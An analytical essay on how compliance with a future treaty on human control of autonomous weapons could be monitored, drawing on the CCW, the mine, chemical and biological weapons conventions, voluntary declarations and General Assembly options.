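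The review conference opened on 16 November with the same dispute. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) and Løvold, who wrote from Geneva. The planned agenda included a review of the convention and its existing protocols, but it is unclear how much of that review took place. Løvold's account of the last days covers only the GGE's new mandate, which delegates negotiated behind closed doors until early on Saturday morning. The dispute delayed the conference, but the public accounts do not establish that it was the only reason for an incomplete review. The time spent on the mandate may have mattered as much.

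### What a state under scrutiny can block

Suppose a protocol on autonomous weapons is in force and its parties make decisions by consensus at an annual conference. One party's munitions have struck several buses, but its government states in its yearly report that human control is unchanged. Other governments want the conference to examine the strikes.

The state can refuse to adopt an agenda that includes them. If it gives way, perhaps because the item has a harmless title, the conference can discuss the item. But delegates also adopt the final document by consensus, so the state can insist on removing any finding that its control is inadequate. Even if it accepts a mild finding, it can refuse the remedy, such as a trial of the stop command in front of foreign experts. At each stage, an ally can object on the state's behalf to spare it embarrassment.

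The 2026 dispute shows that a state can also try to limit the evidence that reaches the meeting. Much of the independent information about the buses would come from observers, such as the ICRC or a campaign group with contacts in the area. Under Russia's conditions, the state under discussion could have stopped all of them by complaining about one. The EU would lose the least from such a rule, because all 27 of its members are parties and can make the same accusations in their own names, an alternative that most other observers lack.

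A veto affects meetings even when nobody uses it, because a president who wants the conference to finish on time has good reason to leave contentious cases off the draft agenda. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Consensus began as a custom. According to a United Nations summary record of the 2006 review conference, the parties had worked by consensus and "had not taken any decision by vote". In practice, a state that benefits from the custom can block attempts to change it.

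National reporting can continue even when a meeting is blocked. The 2025 landmine conference had no agreed agenda but still had 68 national reports, because the protocol itself requires them, regardless of what the conference decides. A protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise oblige states to publish their reports on a fixed date and instruct the support unit to compile the changes since the previous year. Others could then read a state's figures even if it refused to discuss them. The protocol could also let a certain number of parties call a meeting of experts.

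### The case for staying in the convention

Supporters of the CCW reply that a stricter review body would be of little use without the states that build most of the weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine are all parties to the convention and all sent a landmine report in 2025. Several of them have stayed out of the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which other governments negotiated outside the CCW. They take part in the CCW partly because it works by consensus, so no majority can impose a rule or a finding on them. The 2006 draft notes "with satisfaction" that no state had used the convention's withdrawal clause.

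This is a strong argument for keeping the military powers involved, and the landmine reports are evidence that they will report something to other governments every year. It is a weaker argument for the present form of review, because their attendance has not led to any outside check on what they report. The membership also has gaps. Iran and North Korea are not parties, and Armenia and Azerbaijan attended the 2025 annual meeting only as observers. Azerbaijan used loitering munitions extensively in the two countries' 2020 war.

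In the first years, detailed reports from the military powers may well be more useful than a strict inspection regime without them. But the reporting forms would need new questions, because the existing forms would let a state comply by repeating the previous year's answers.

### Changes by decision and changes by protocol

The parties can change much of the machinery by a decision at an annual meeting or review conference. They adopted the compliance report forms this way in 2007, and a later review conference set the deadline of 31 March. A decision needs no ratification, but a later meeting can reverse it. It creates expectations rather than legal duties, whereas a protocol binds the states that accept it.

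| Part of the machinery | What a decision could do | What would need a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly reports | Add a form with figures on human control, which states would be expected to complete | Make the report a legal duty |
| Publication | Encourage states to make their reports public | Require it |
| Pool of experts | Let a party ask about another party's weapons | Oblige that party to answer and to admit the experts |
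| Comparison of reports | Give the task and a budget to the support unit | Guarantee the comparison even if later meetings cannot agree |
| Attack records | Invite states to keep sealed records | Oblige states to keep them and produce them on request |
| Annual discussion | Restore a full debate on compliance | Create a separate conference with its own voting rules |

A decision on the first row would be the easiest place to start. States could begin reporting while the GGE is still drafting its instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the early reports would show which figures governments are willing to give. The decision would still need consensus, so the reporting form would probably be voluntary and leave out the most sensitive questions.

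By custom, the parties to the CCW adopt a new protocol by consensus, but only 20 states need to accept it for it to enter into force six months later. Only states that had accepted the protocol would be full members of its conference. Under the landmine protocol, other parties to the CCW attend as observers, so a state that stayed outside a protocol on autonomous weapons would have no veto over its agenda and would not have to report. A state that joined would have to report, and it could block the agenda unless the protocol allowed the conference to decide by majority.

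The powers that dislike outside scrutiny would have to not block such a voting clause when the CCW's parties adopt the protocol. They might accept it if they did not intend to join, since states have accepted the adoption of protocols that they stayed out of for years. Britain and Israel were already parties to the convention when Protocol V was adopted in 2003, but Britain joined that protocol only in 2024, and Israel had not joined by November 2025.

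## Mine, chemical and biological weapons treaties as models

The CCW works by consensus, so a state under suspicion can block scrutiny, but other treaties have different arrangements. Under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, states report every year and a group of campaigners checks the reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a professional inspectorate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them collapsed in 2001. All three treaties ban things that people can find and identify, such as a mine or a flask of nerve agent. How many of their methods would work for human control depends largely on how many can do without a physical object to examine.

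### Reports under the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, while the CCW's separate landmine protocol only restricts these mines. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, as ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) explains.

By 30 April every year, each party has to report the number and types of mines in stock, the location of minefields, the progress of destruction and clearance, and the number of mines it keeps for training. Readers can check these figures against earlier ones. If a state declared 50,000 mines last year and has since destroyed 20,000, this year's report should show 30,000.

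In December 2025 the parties to the mine ban treaty noted that the reporting rate "remains low", according to the United Nations record of their meeting. Only around half of them have reported in recent years. Many have nothing new to declare. A progress report (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025) lists 114 of the 166 parties as still having obligations to fulfil, so the other 52 would mostly be confirming that they have no mines. The parties have created a simpler form for such states. In March 2025 the compliance committee wrote to every party to remind it of the deadline, according to the committee's observations (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

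A missing report from a country without mines does little harm. States with autonomous weapons would need to keep reporting, because the next software update or staff cut may change how much control people have. A reporting rate of 50% would therefore do more damage to a treaty on human control than to a mine treaty, especially if the states with the most weapons were among those that failed to report.

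The most thorough reports come from states that miss a deadline. A party that cannot clear its minefields in time has to ask the others for an extension, and a committee of parties analyses the request before the parties decide on it at their meeting. Twelve states presented requests in December 2025. The parties gave Angola an extension to the end of 2030 and asked it to report every year on its progress against its plan, including yearly targets, survey results and funding. They noted that the plan "lends itself well to be monitored".

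A treaty on human control could use a similar procedure for exceptions. An army that wanted one operator to supervise more munitions than the treaty allowed would have to ask first, justify the change and answer questions about the results each year. But while other governments can usually tell when a state has missed a clearance deadline, because the minefield is still there, they would have much more trouble discovering that an army had changed its staffing without asking.

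### A complaint about new mines

A party that suspects another of a violation can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to a meeting of the parties, which may send up to nine experts on a fact-finding mission. A majority of the parties present and voting can approve the mission, so the accused state has no veto. The experts may stay for up to 14 days, and the host may protect sensitive equipment. In more than 25 years the parties appear never to have sent such a mission.

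Thailand used the procedure in 2025, after mines injured Thai soldiers along the disputed border with Cambodia. It accused Cambodia of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied. In August Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) requested clarification of four incidents between 16 July and 12 August and enclosed its evidence. The Nation, a Thai newspaper, reports that Thailand found Cambodia's explanation "less than satisfactory". In December the ministry told the treaty's parties that another incident had occurred two weeks after the two governments signed a declaration in Kuala Lumpur. It asked for the Secretary-General's help in setting up an independent fact-finding mission.

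The treaty's compliance committee had been in contact with both governments, and the meeting "took note" of its work and of both sides' views. It is unclear whether a mission went to the border in 2026. Majority voting removes the accused state's veto, but other governments must still be willing to vote against that state, and few want to take sides between neighbours who have just been fighting.

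The case also shows that finding a banned weapon doesn't establish who used it. Experts can lift a mine, identify the model, estimate from its condition whether it has been in the ground for months or decades, and compare it with the types each state has declared. They would still have to work out who laid it, which is a question about conduct. It would be harder to establish whether a person chose the target of a loitering munition, and investigators would usually have only fragments of the weapon to examine.

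### Campaigners as monitors

Much of the public evidence on compliance comes from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research programme run by ICBL-CMC, the merged international campaigns against these two weapons. The Monitor published its first report in 1999, the year the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force. Its researchers compare governments' reports with information from clearance organisations, the media and people in the affected areas.

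Landmine Monitor (2025) lists Greece and Ukraine as violating the treaty because they missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 for destroying their stocks. It reports both Thailand's accusation and Cambodia's denial. It also finds increasing indications that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though on an unclear scale, and cites signs on social media that Ukrainian companies and individuals were making them. The official record of the December meeting also describes Greece and Ukraine as non-compliant over their stocks, so the campaigners and the governments agree on at least that point.

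The researchers also track changes from year to year. Landmine Monitor reports that the parties cleared much less land in 2024 than in either of the two previous years, and that nobody had satisfactorily explained the drop. It recorded 6,279 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants that year. The next edition records at least 6,929 for 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an announcement by the British mine clearance charity MAG. Such a series is possible for mines because cleared land is measured the same way every year, and because hospitals, villagers and clearance teams have much of the information. A monitor of human control would need the same kind of series, but armed forces have nearly all the information on decision times and override rates.

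Because the programme belongs to a campaign, a government that dislikes its findings can call it partisan. The researchers reduce this risk by separating allegations from findings and printing denials. They also criticise countries whose support the campaign wants to keep.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states were out by the end of December, and Finland and Poland early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon has since joined, and MAG puts the number of parties at 162.

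Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty delays the withdrawal of a state at war until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead informed the Secretary-General that it had "suspended" the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland sent formal objections. The December meeting affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension and invited Ukraine to keep talking to the treaty's officials. Ukraine remained legally bound because of the clause on wartime withdrawal, but reports of new mines continued.

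The five governments that withdrew were reacting to a military threat and wanted the option of using mines. The yearly reports and the complaints procedure do not seem to have driven them out. Opponents of strict monitoring may still see the exits as a warning that armed forces will abandon any treaty that constrains them in a crisis. For autonomous weapons, the exits suggest that the severity of the limits will influence withdrawals more than the paperwork will, although inspections of weapons in service would be a far greater burden than a yearly form.

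Withdrawal also ends the duty to report. Finland had kept more than 12,000 mines for training and research, one of the two largest such stocks, and no longer has to declare them. The Monitor can keep reporting on states that withdraw, because it also covers states outside the treaty. Its 2025 edition lists 12 such states as mine producers, including China, India and Russia. An independent monitor would be particularly useful for a treaty on human control, because a government that felt threatened might withdraw just as it was giving its operators less time to decide.

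### A possible monitor for autonomous weapons

The Stop Killer Robots coalition has a research team, Automated Decision Research, that could grow into something similar. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows how the team reads governments' statements and records which ones want to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. The team counted 46 such states at the end of 2025, 26 more after the March 2026 session and another four in September, for a total of 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. The coalition has also published a figure of 66, so even a count of public statements depends on the date and the method.

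The team also compiles the coalition's tally of 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and tracks who speaks at the meetings. In March 2026 it recorded statements by 49 countries, and Russia spoke most often. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Because the team lists the states behind its main count, a government can object if it is listed wrongly.

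All these figures concern what diplomats say in meetings, so a government's entry would not change if its army used its weapons differently. Automated Decision Research also has a section on particular weapons systems, but most public information about weapons comes from manufacturers and armed forces, who tend to describe what a weapon can do, sometimes with exaggeration, and seldom how a crew uses it.

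The Landmine Monitor had official reports to check almost from the start, but a monitor of human control would have none until a treaty or a decision by governments required them. It could begin by sending every defence ministry the same short list of questions each year. Many would refuse to answer, but publishing the refusals alongside the answers would at least show which governments had become more or less open. After that, the monitor would need local researchers, engineers who can examine wrecked weapons, and ways to protect soldiers who give it information, all of which would cost much more than reading statements.

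### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance, with roughly 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €80 million in the mid-2020s. Its inspectors watched governments destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

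Most of the continuing work concerns civilian industry. Each state declares its plants that make or handle certain chemicals above set quantities. The convention lists the chemicals in three schedules according to the risk they pose:

- Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use.
- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas.
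- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics.

States also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, because their equipment might be suitable for producing weapons.

The OPCW has usually planned 241 industrial inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If all were equally likely to be chosen, a given plant would have about a 5% chance of a visit in one year and a 22% chance over five years, but inspectors visit riskier plants more often. They compare production records with the state's declaration, tour the plant and sometimes take samples. To protect trade secrets, they can set their instrument to search only for chemicals in the OPCW's database, so they learn whether a nerve agent is present but not what else the company makes.

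This last technique would suit autonomous weapons well, since a test device could likewise report only whether a munition had carried out a stop command in time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's notice periods transfer less well to autonomous weapons. Inspectors announce a visit to a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours ahead, and a visit to a Schedule 3 plant at least 120 hours ahead. Even with five days' notice, a company would struggle to remove a production line and every trace of nerve agent, but an army could double the number of operators in a control room within an hour and return to the usual number once the inspectors had left.

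The convention also lets any party request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. The accused state may cover sensitive displays, log off computers and let inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random, but it must then try to resolve the inspectors' suspicions in some other way.

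No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one risks a public failure if the inspectors find nothing, and it may have to reveal intelligence to choose the right building. It may also expect the accused state to retaliate with its own request. The possibility of an inspection could still deter some violations, though nobody can measure how many. The access rules are a useful precedent because 193 governments have agreed in principle to let foreign inspectors into secret military sites under certain conditions. Under similar rules, inspectors in a drone control room might pick three of 20 consoles at random and watch a drill with the maps covered.

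### Banning a purpose and banning a lack of control

The convention's definition of a chemical weapon depends mainly on purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". For example, chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules and a waterworks may store tonnes of it, but an air force that drops one cylinder of it on a town to poison people has used a chemical weapon.

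A treaty on human control could copy this structure. It would prohibit any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself unless the state keeps it under human control and its settings, staffing and communications are consistent with such control. The rule would not depend on a particular technology. The second condition would let inspectors infer something about control from facts they can observe. A small laboratory with ten tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient is not plausibly using it for medical research. Likewise, an army that gives one person two seconds to approve each target for 200 munitions cannot plausibly claim that this person judges every attack.

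The comparison works for such extreme cases but is less helpful for cases in between, because purifying water and poisoning people are different activities, while human control is a matter of degree. Twenty munitions per operator may be reasonable over open sea but reckless over a town, so someone would have to set thresholds for different situations or judge each case.

Chemical inspectors can also check whether quantities add up. If a plant bought 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol and used 480 tonnes in ink, they can ask where the other 20 tonnes are. Inspectors of autonomous weapons can't account for an operator's attention in this way. At most, they can divide the operator's working hours by the number of decisions, which gives an upper limit on the average time spent on each decision but doesn't show what the operator thought about.

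The purpose rule is hardest to police for chlorine, because many people have it for good reasons and need only a container and an aircraft to misuse it. Autonomous weapons are more like chlorine than sarin in this respect, because an army can lawfully own them and misuse them just by changing a setting.

The OPCW has had to investigate chlorine attacks after they happened. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, over the objections of Russia and Syria, to create a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In January 2023 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. It relied on samples, witnesses, images and calculations of how the cylinders had fallen and the gas had spread.

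The chemical weapons investigations in Syria are the best precedent among these treaties for checking conduct. They include a finding against a government that denied the accusations, though reaching it took almost five years. The investigators could rely on injuries and chemical traces that only a banned weapon would leave. A missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a program chose the target, so investigators of human control would depend much more on the attacker's secret records or on a soldier willing to talk.

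### Scientific advice and five-yearly reviews

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 experts. Governments nominate candidates and the director-general appoints the members, who serve in a personal capacity. The board meets about twice a year, sets up temporary groups on particular subjects and writes a report on scientific developments for each five-yearly review conference. Because the board does not accuse states of violations, its members can speak fairly freely and governments have little reason to fight over its work.

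Updating the schedules is quicker than amending the convention. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If one does, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The parties changed the schedules for the first time after assassins used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. In November 2019 they agreed to add this family of chemicals, and the additions took effect in June 2020. The ban already covered Novichoks under the purpose rule, so the 27-month delay affected declarations and routine inspections but not the ban itself.

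Twenty-seven months would be a long time to change a technical annex on autonomous weapons, although the treaty's general duty would apply in the meantime. A similar board could propose changes to the annex and set the exercises in which national reviewers assess a fictional weapon.

The review conferences of 2018 and 2023 ended without an agreed final document, mainly because of disputes over Syria and Russia. Inspections still continued because the convention requires them and the OPCW has a permanent staff. The CCW's landmine reports similarly continued in 2025.

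### Biological weapons and the failure of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and almost 190 states have joined. It has no inspectorate. A party that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to enter the plant. President Yeltsin admitted the cause only in 1992.

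Governments began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chair's draft, about 200 pages long, provided for declarations, visits to randomly selected facilities and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Other governments were unwilling to continue without the United States, and the negotiations ended.

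The first part of this objection is serious. The same fermenter can produce vaccine or anthrax, and a small culture can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so inspectors might find a clean laboratory and draw the wrong conclusion. Verifying human control presents the same difficulty, because a munition could wait for approval during an inspection and attack on its own a week later. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would make cheating harder and riskier, even if not impossible. That seems right as long as nobody treats a clean inspection as proof of compliance. Governments have agreed on no replacement in the 25 years since 2001, which also counts against rejecting imperfect verification in the hope of something better.

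The remaining system, which dates from 1986, relies on voluntary returns. Every April, states are supposed to share information on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. For many years fewer than half did so, and the share has only recently risen slightly above half. Some returns are public and others go only to governments. No official body checks their accuracy. The support unit in Geneva has about four staff and can do little more than collect them.

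In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its topics. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it was still meeting in December 2026. In a message to the group on 7 December, Secretary-General Guterres noted that the convention still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

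A scientific body would be the easiest of these to create, and the UN's disarmament researchers have tried to help. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes meetings on scientific advice and practical tools. But some governments want progress on cooperation or verification at the same time, which has delayed the scientific body. Meanwhile, the range of threats is growing, and Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture and materiel. To avoid a similar delay, states that want an expert board for autonomous weapons would do well to propose it separately from inspections.

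### Checking objects and checking conduct

The three treaties ban possession, with small exceptions. A single undeclared crate of mines or nerve-agent shells is therefore strong evidence of a violation, and it may stay in the same depot for years. Human Rights Watch notes that the treaties on mines and chemical weapons also ban development, production and transfer, because a ban on use alone would not be enough. Each of these activities gives investigators another chance to find evidence before anyone uses the weapon.

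A rule on human control lets states own most of the weapons but restricts how they use them. The campaigners' proposed general duty on the use of force takes this approach furthest. Human Rights Watch favours regulating conduct partly because several people and programs may contribute to one decision on a target. The argument is sound, but it means that a violation may last only a few seconds, while several people each assume that somebody else has checked. An inspector who arrives later may find evidence of it only in logs and people's memories.

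Most of the rules under discussion concern weapons that are lawful only with enough human control. But some autonomous weapons would be unlawful however people used them, such as one with a target profile of a human body under the ICRC's proposed ban, and an inspector could treat these much like mines. The investigation of Douma also shows that outsiders can sometimes establish how people acted in a war.

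Yearly reports can still be useful despite this difference if they cover indicators of conduct, such as decision time, as well as the number of munitions. Readers could compare the figures on conduct from year to year, as they do with landmine figures. However, a government could invent them more easily, because readers could not confirm them by counting anything in the field.

An expert board would be the easiest part of these treaties to adapt to autonomous weapons, because it follows technology, designs tests and proposes better questions without needing access to battlefields or secret files. It may be even more useful for software than for chemistry, because autonomous weapons change faster than chemical ones.

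An independent monitor would still work, but with weaker evidence. Local researchers can document who died, collect the remains of a munition, and publish what a government refuses to disclose, but they will seldom learn what the operator did. The monitor would probably be most effective at comparing a government's statements over time and finding attacks missing from its reports.

Site inspection loses the most value, because a visit shows only what a crew does while inspectors are watching. In a control room, inspectors could time the stop command, see whether switching to automatic mode requires a commander's key, and confirm that the recording equipment works. These checks would rule out some false claims, since a crew with no means of stopping a weapon cannot control it after launch. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had working controls and a person at the console, and would probably have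 passed.

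## Voluntary declarations and the General Assembly

Governments could begin reporting on human control without a treaty. Since 2023, many have made voluntary promises about military AI, in an American declaration and at three international summits, and the UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year. The promises cover much of what a monitor would want to know about, such as testing, training and incident records, but they don't require any government to report whether it has kept them.

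### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. It covers all military AI, including autonomous weapons, and its ten measures are recommendations with no legal force. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of weapons and other "high-consequence applications". Testing should continue throughout a system's life, and if the system learns by itself or receives continuous updates, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

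The measure on updates addresses modified weapons, an issue the GGE left unresolved in 2026, but it covers only the machine. If an army gave each operator ten munitions instead of two, the safety features would be as good as before, so the measure would not help.

The provisions on openness are weak. Documentation should be "auditable by" a state's own defence personnel, which gives other governments no access. The endorsing states promise to "release appropriate information" on how they implement the measures, but the text sets no date, form or recipient, so a government could treat a single press release as enough.

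By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China, Russia, India and Israel had not. That month, delegates from 60 countries, 14 of them observers, met near Washington and set up three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the group on testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal the one on training and documentation, and Austria the one on legal reviews and senior oversight. One Pentagon official hoped to move from principles to benchmarks and metrics that states could use to show they were following those principles.

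Mark Montgomery, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, dismissed the group as "information sharing not policymaking" in comments published by The Blaze. Information sharing would be useful for monitoring, but the governments met in private. Mallory Stewart, then the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, considered this an advantage because governments could discuss the difficulties they were having. Officials probably are more candid about failures in closed meetings, but outsiders cannot compare what a government admitted one year with what it claims the next.

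The delegates planned a second conference for 2025, which apparently never took place. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported in February 2026 that the process had stopped after the change of administration in Washington. There is no public sign that it has resumed. The endorsing states can still follow the ten measures, but they no longer meet regularly to ask one another about them.

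### Three summits and a shrinking list of signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also admit companies, academics and campaigners. Each summit produced a document that states could endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, compares support for these documents. The figure for A Coruña is from the later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

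| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

China rejected the Seoul document mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present signed at first. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

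Some governments may not have signed the A Coruña document because it is more practical than its predecessors and therefore more demanding. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the decline to politics instead, arguing that countries unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the totals. The 45 signatories still include several states with large armed forces or recent experience of drone warfare, among them Britain, France, Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine.

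REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) invites states to do several things that would help a monitor:

- update risk assessments when a system, its surroundings or the threats change;
- tie each system to the uses for which testers have validated it;
- keep audit trails and a mechanism for reporting incidents;
- have clear procedures for reviews after an operation;
- appoint an official to coordinate responsible use of AI.

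The first of these would have been useful for Patriot in 2003. But the document lists all five as national measures, so an armed force would report an incident to its own ministry. Internationally, states may voluntarily share information on their policies, oversight and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". They may also explore visits to one another's facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The document contains no request for anyone to report at the next summit on what they have done.

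A commission set up by the Dutch government recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue, which could have received such reports. RSIS notes that the summit left this mechanism out, and thinks states are wary of the cost of new international bodies. When the summit closed, nobody had announced a fourth summit.

### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

The General Assembly has 193 members, including Iran and North Korea, which are outside the CCW. It decides by vote, so no single state can block a decision. In December 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. A year later it ordered two days of open consultations in New York (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). States held them in May 2025.

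The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told that meeting that discussions outside his group could cover topics it had neither the mandate nor the time to address. But he also defended consensus in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, saying he preferred a slower agreement that everybody supported to a quick one with little support among states with significant armed forces.

The next resolution was more modest. The Assembly's First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, approved it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) urges the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" and encourages "further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots complained that the resolution did not order new consultations or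 even specify the form of the exchanges.

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 9 abstentions and 5 against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. It is unclear whether the full Assembly has voted yet. Three weeks after the committee's vote, the CCW's parties did not agree to start negotiations, because opposition from two of those five states was enough to prevent it.

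A two-thirds majority of the General Assembly could still set up a working group open to all members, ask the Secretary-General to collect yearly reports, or convene a conference to negotiate a treaty. The UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members voting for recommendations on peace and security, and abstentions do not count. In the October vote, 168 states voted for or against, so 112 votes in favour would have been enough.

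The General Assembly recently convened talks on the wider subject of military AI. United Nations records show that it passed a resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, despite American and Russian opposition. The resolution ordered three days of talks in Geneva and, according to UNODA, a written factual summary for the First Committee. The talks took place in June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered proposals ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, and that Russia firmly opposed binding measures. They agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. The resolution's opponents could not stop the talks, but they did not have to attend or accept anything proposed there.

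The most relevant precedent for a reporting request is the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Assembly created it in 1991 and asked states to report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft and other major weapons every year. More than 120 states reported in its best year, in the early 2000s, but participation has since fallen by about half or more. Readers can check the register by comparing the reports of buyers and sellers. If one state reports selling 50 tanks and the buyer reports receiving 30, readers know that something is wrong. A register of human control would lack this check, because no other government has its own figures on how long a country's operators take to approve a target.

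The General Assembly could go further by convening a negotiating conference, as it did for nuclear weapons. That conference adopted a ban in 2017 by majority vote, with 122 states in favour, but no nuclear-armed state took part or has since joined the treaty. A similar conference on autonomous weapons could adopt detailed rules on reports and inspections over Russia's objections, but the treaty would bind only the states that ratified it.

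The General Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so it cannot oblige a state to report, open its records or admit inspectors. But it can bind members on the UN's own budget, so a majority could fund a small office to receive and compare reports even if some members refused to send any.

The United States objects to the General Assembly's role as much as to the content of the resolutions. In 2025 it warned that the resolution on military AI risked creating "a global governance regime" and called UN decisions on the future of AI a violation of sovereignty. Yet a year later, in the CCW's GGE, it proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they implement their legal obligations. The United States might therefore answer questions in the CCW that it would not answer in the General Assembly.

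### Measures to build confidence

Research institutes have suggested several voluntary steps that could produce information on human control. The simplest is for governments to share their procedures for reviewing weapons, which they can do without discussing any particular weapon.

Incident notifications would be more useful. Irma Arguello of the NPSGlobal Foundation, an Argentine research institute, spoke at the June talks and afterwards published a brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, which includes incident communication and auditability among its practical measures. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea.

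If a munition loses its radio link, crosses a border and hits an empty barn, a call within the hour could persuade the neighbouring state that this was not the start of an attack. The call would reduce the danger of war, but it would not explain why the munition had left its permitted area. For monitoring, states would also need to send a short written account after the investigation, and yearly totals of such incidents, including near misses on their own territory. Governments have a strong interest in making the call, but much less in sending these reports.

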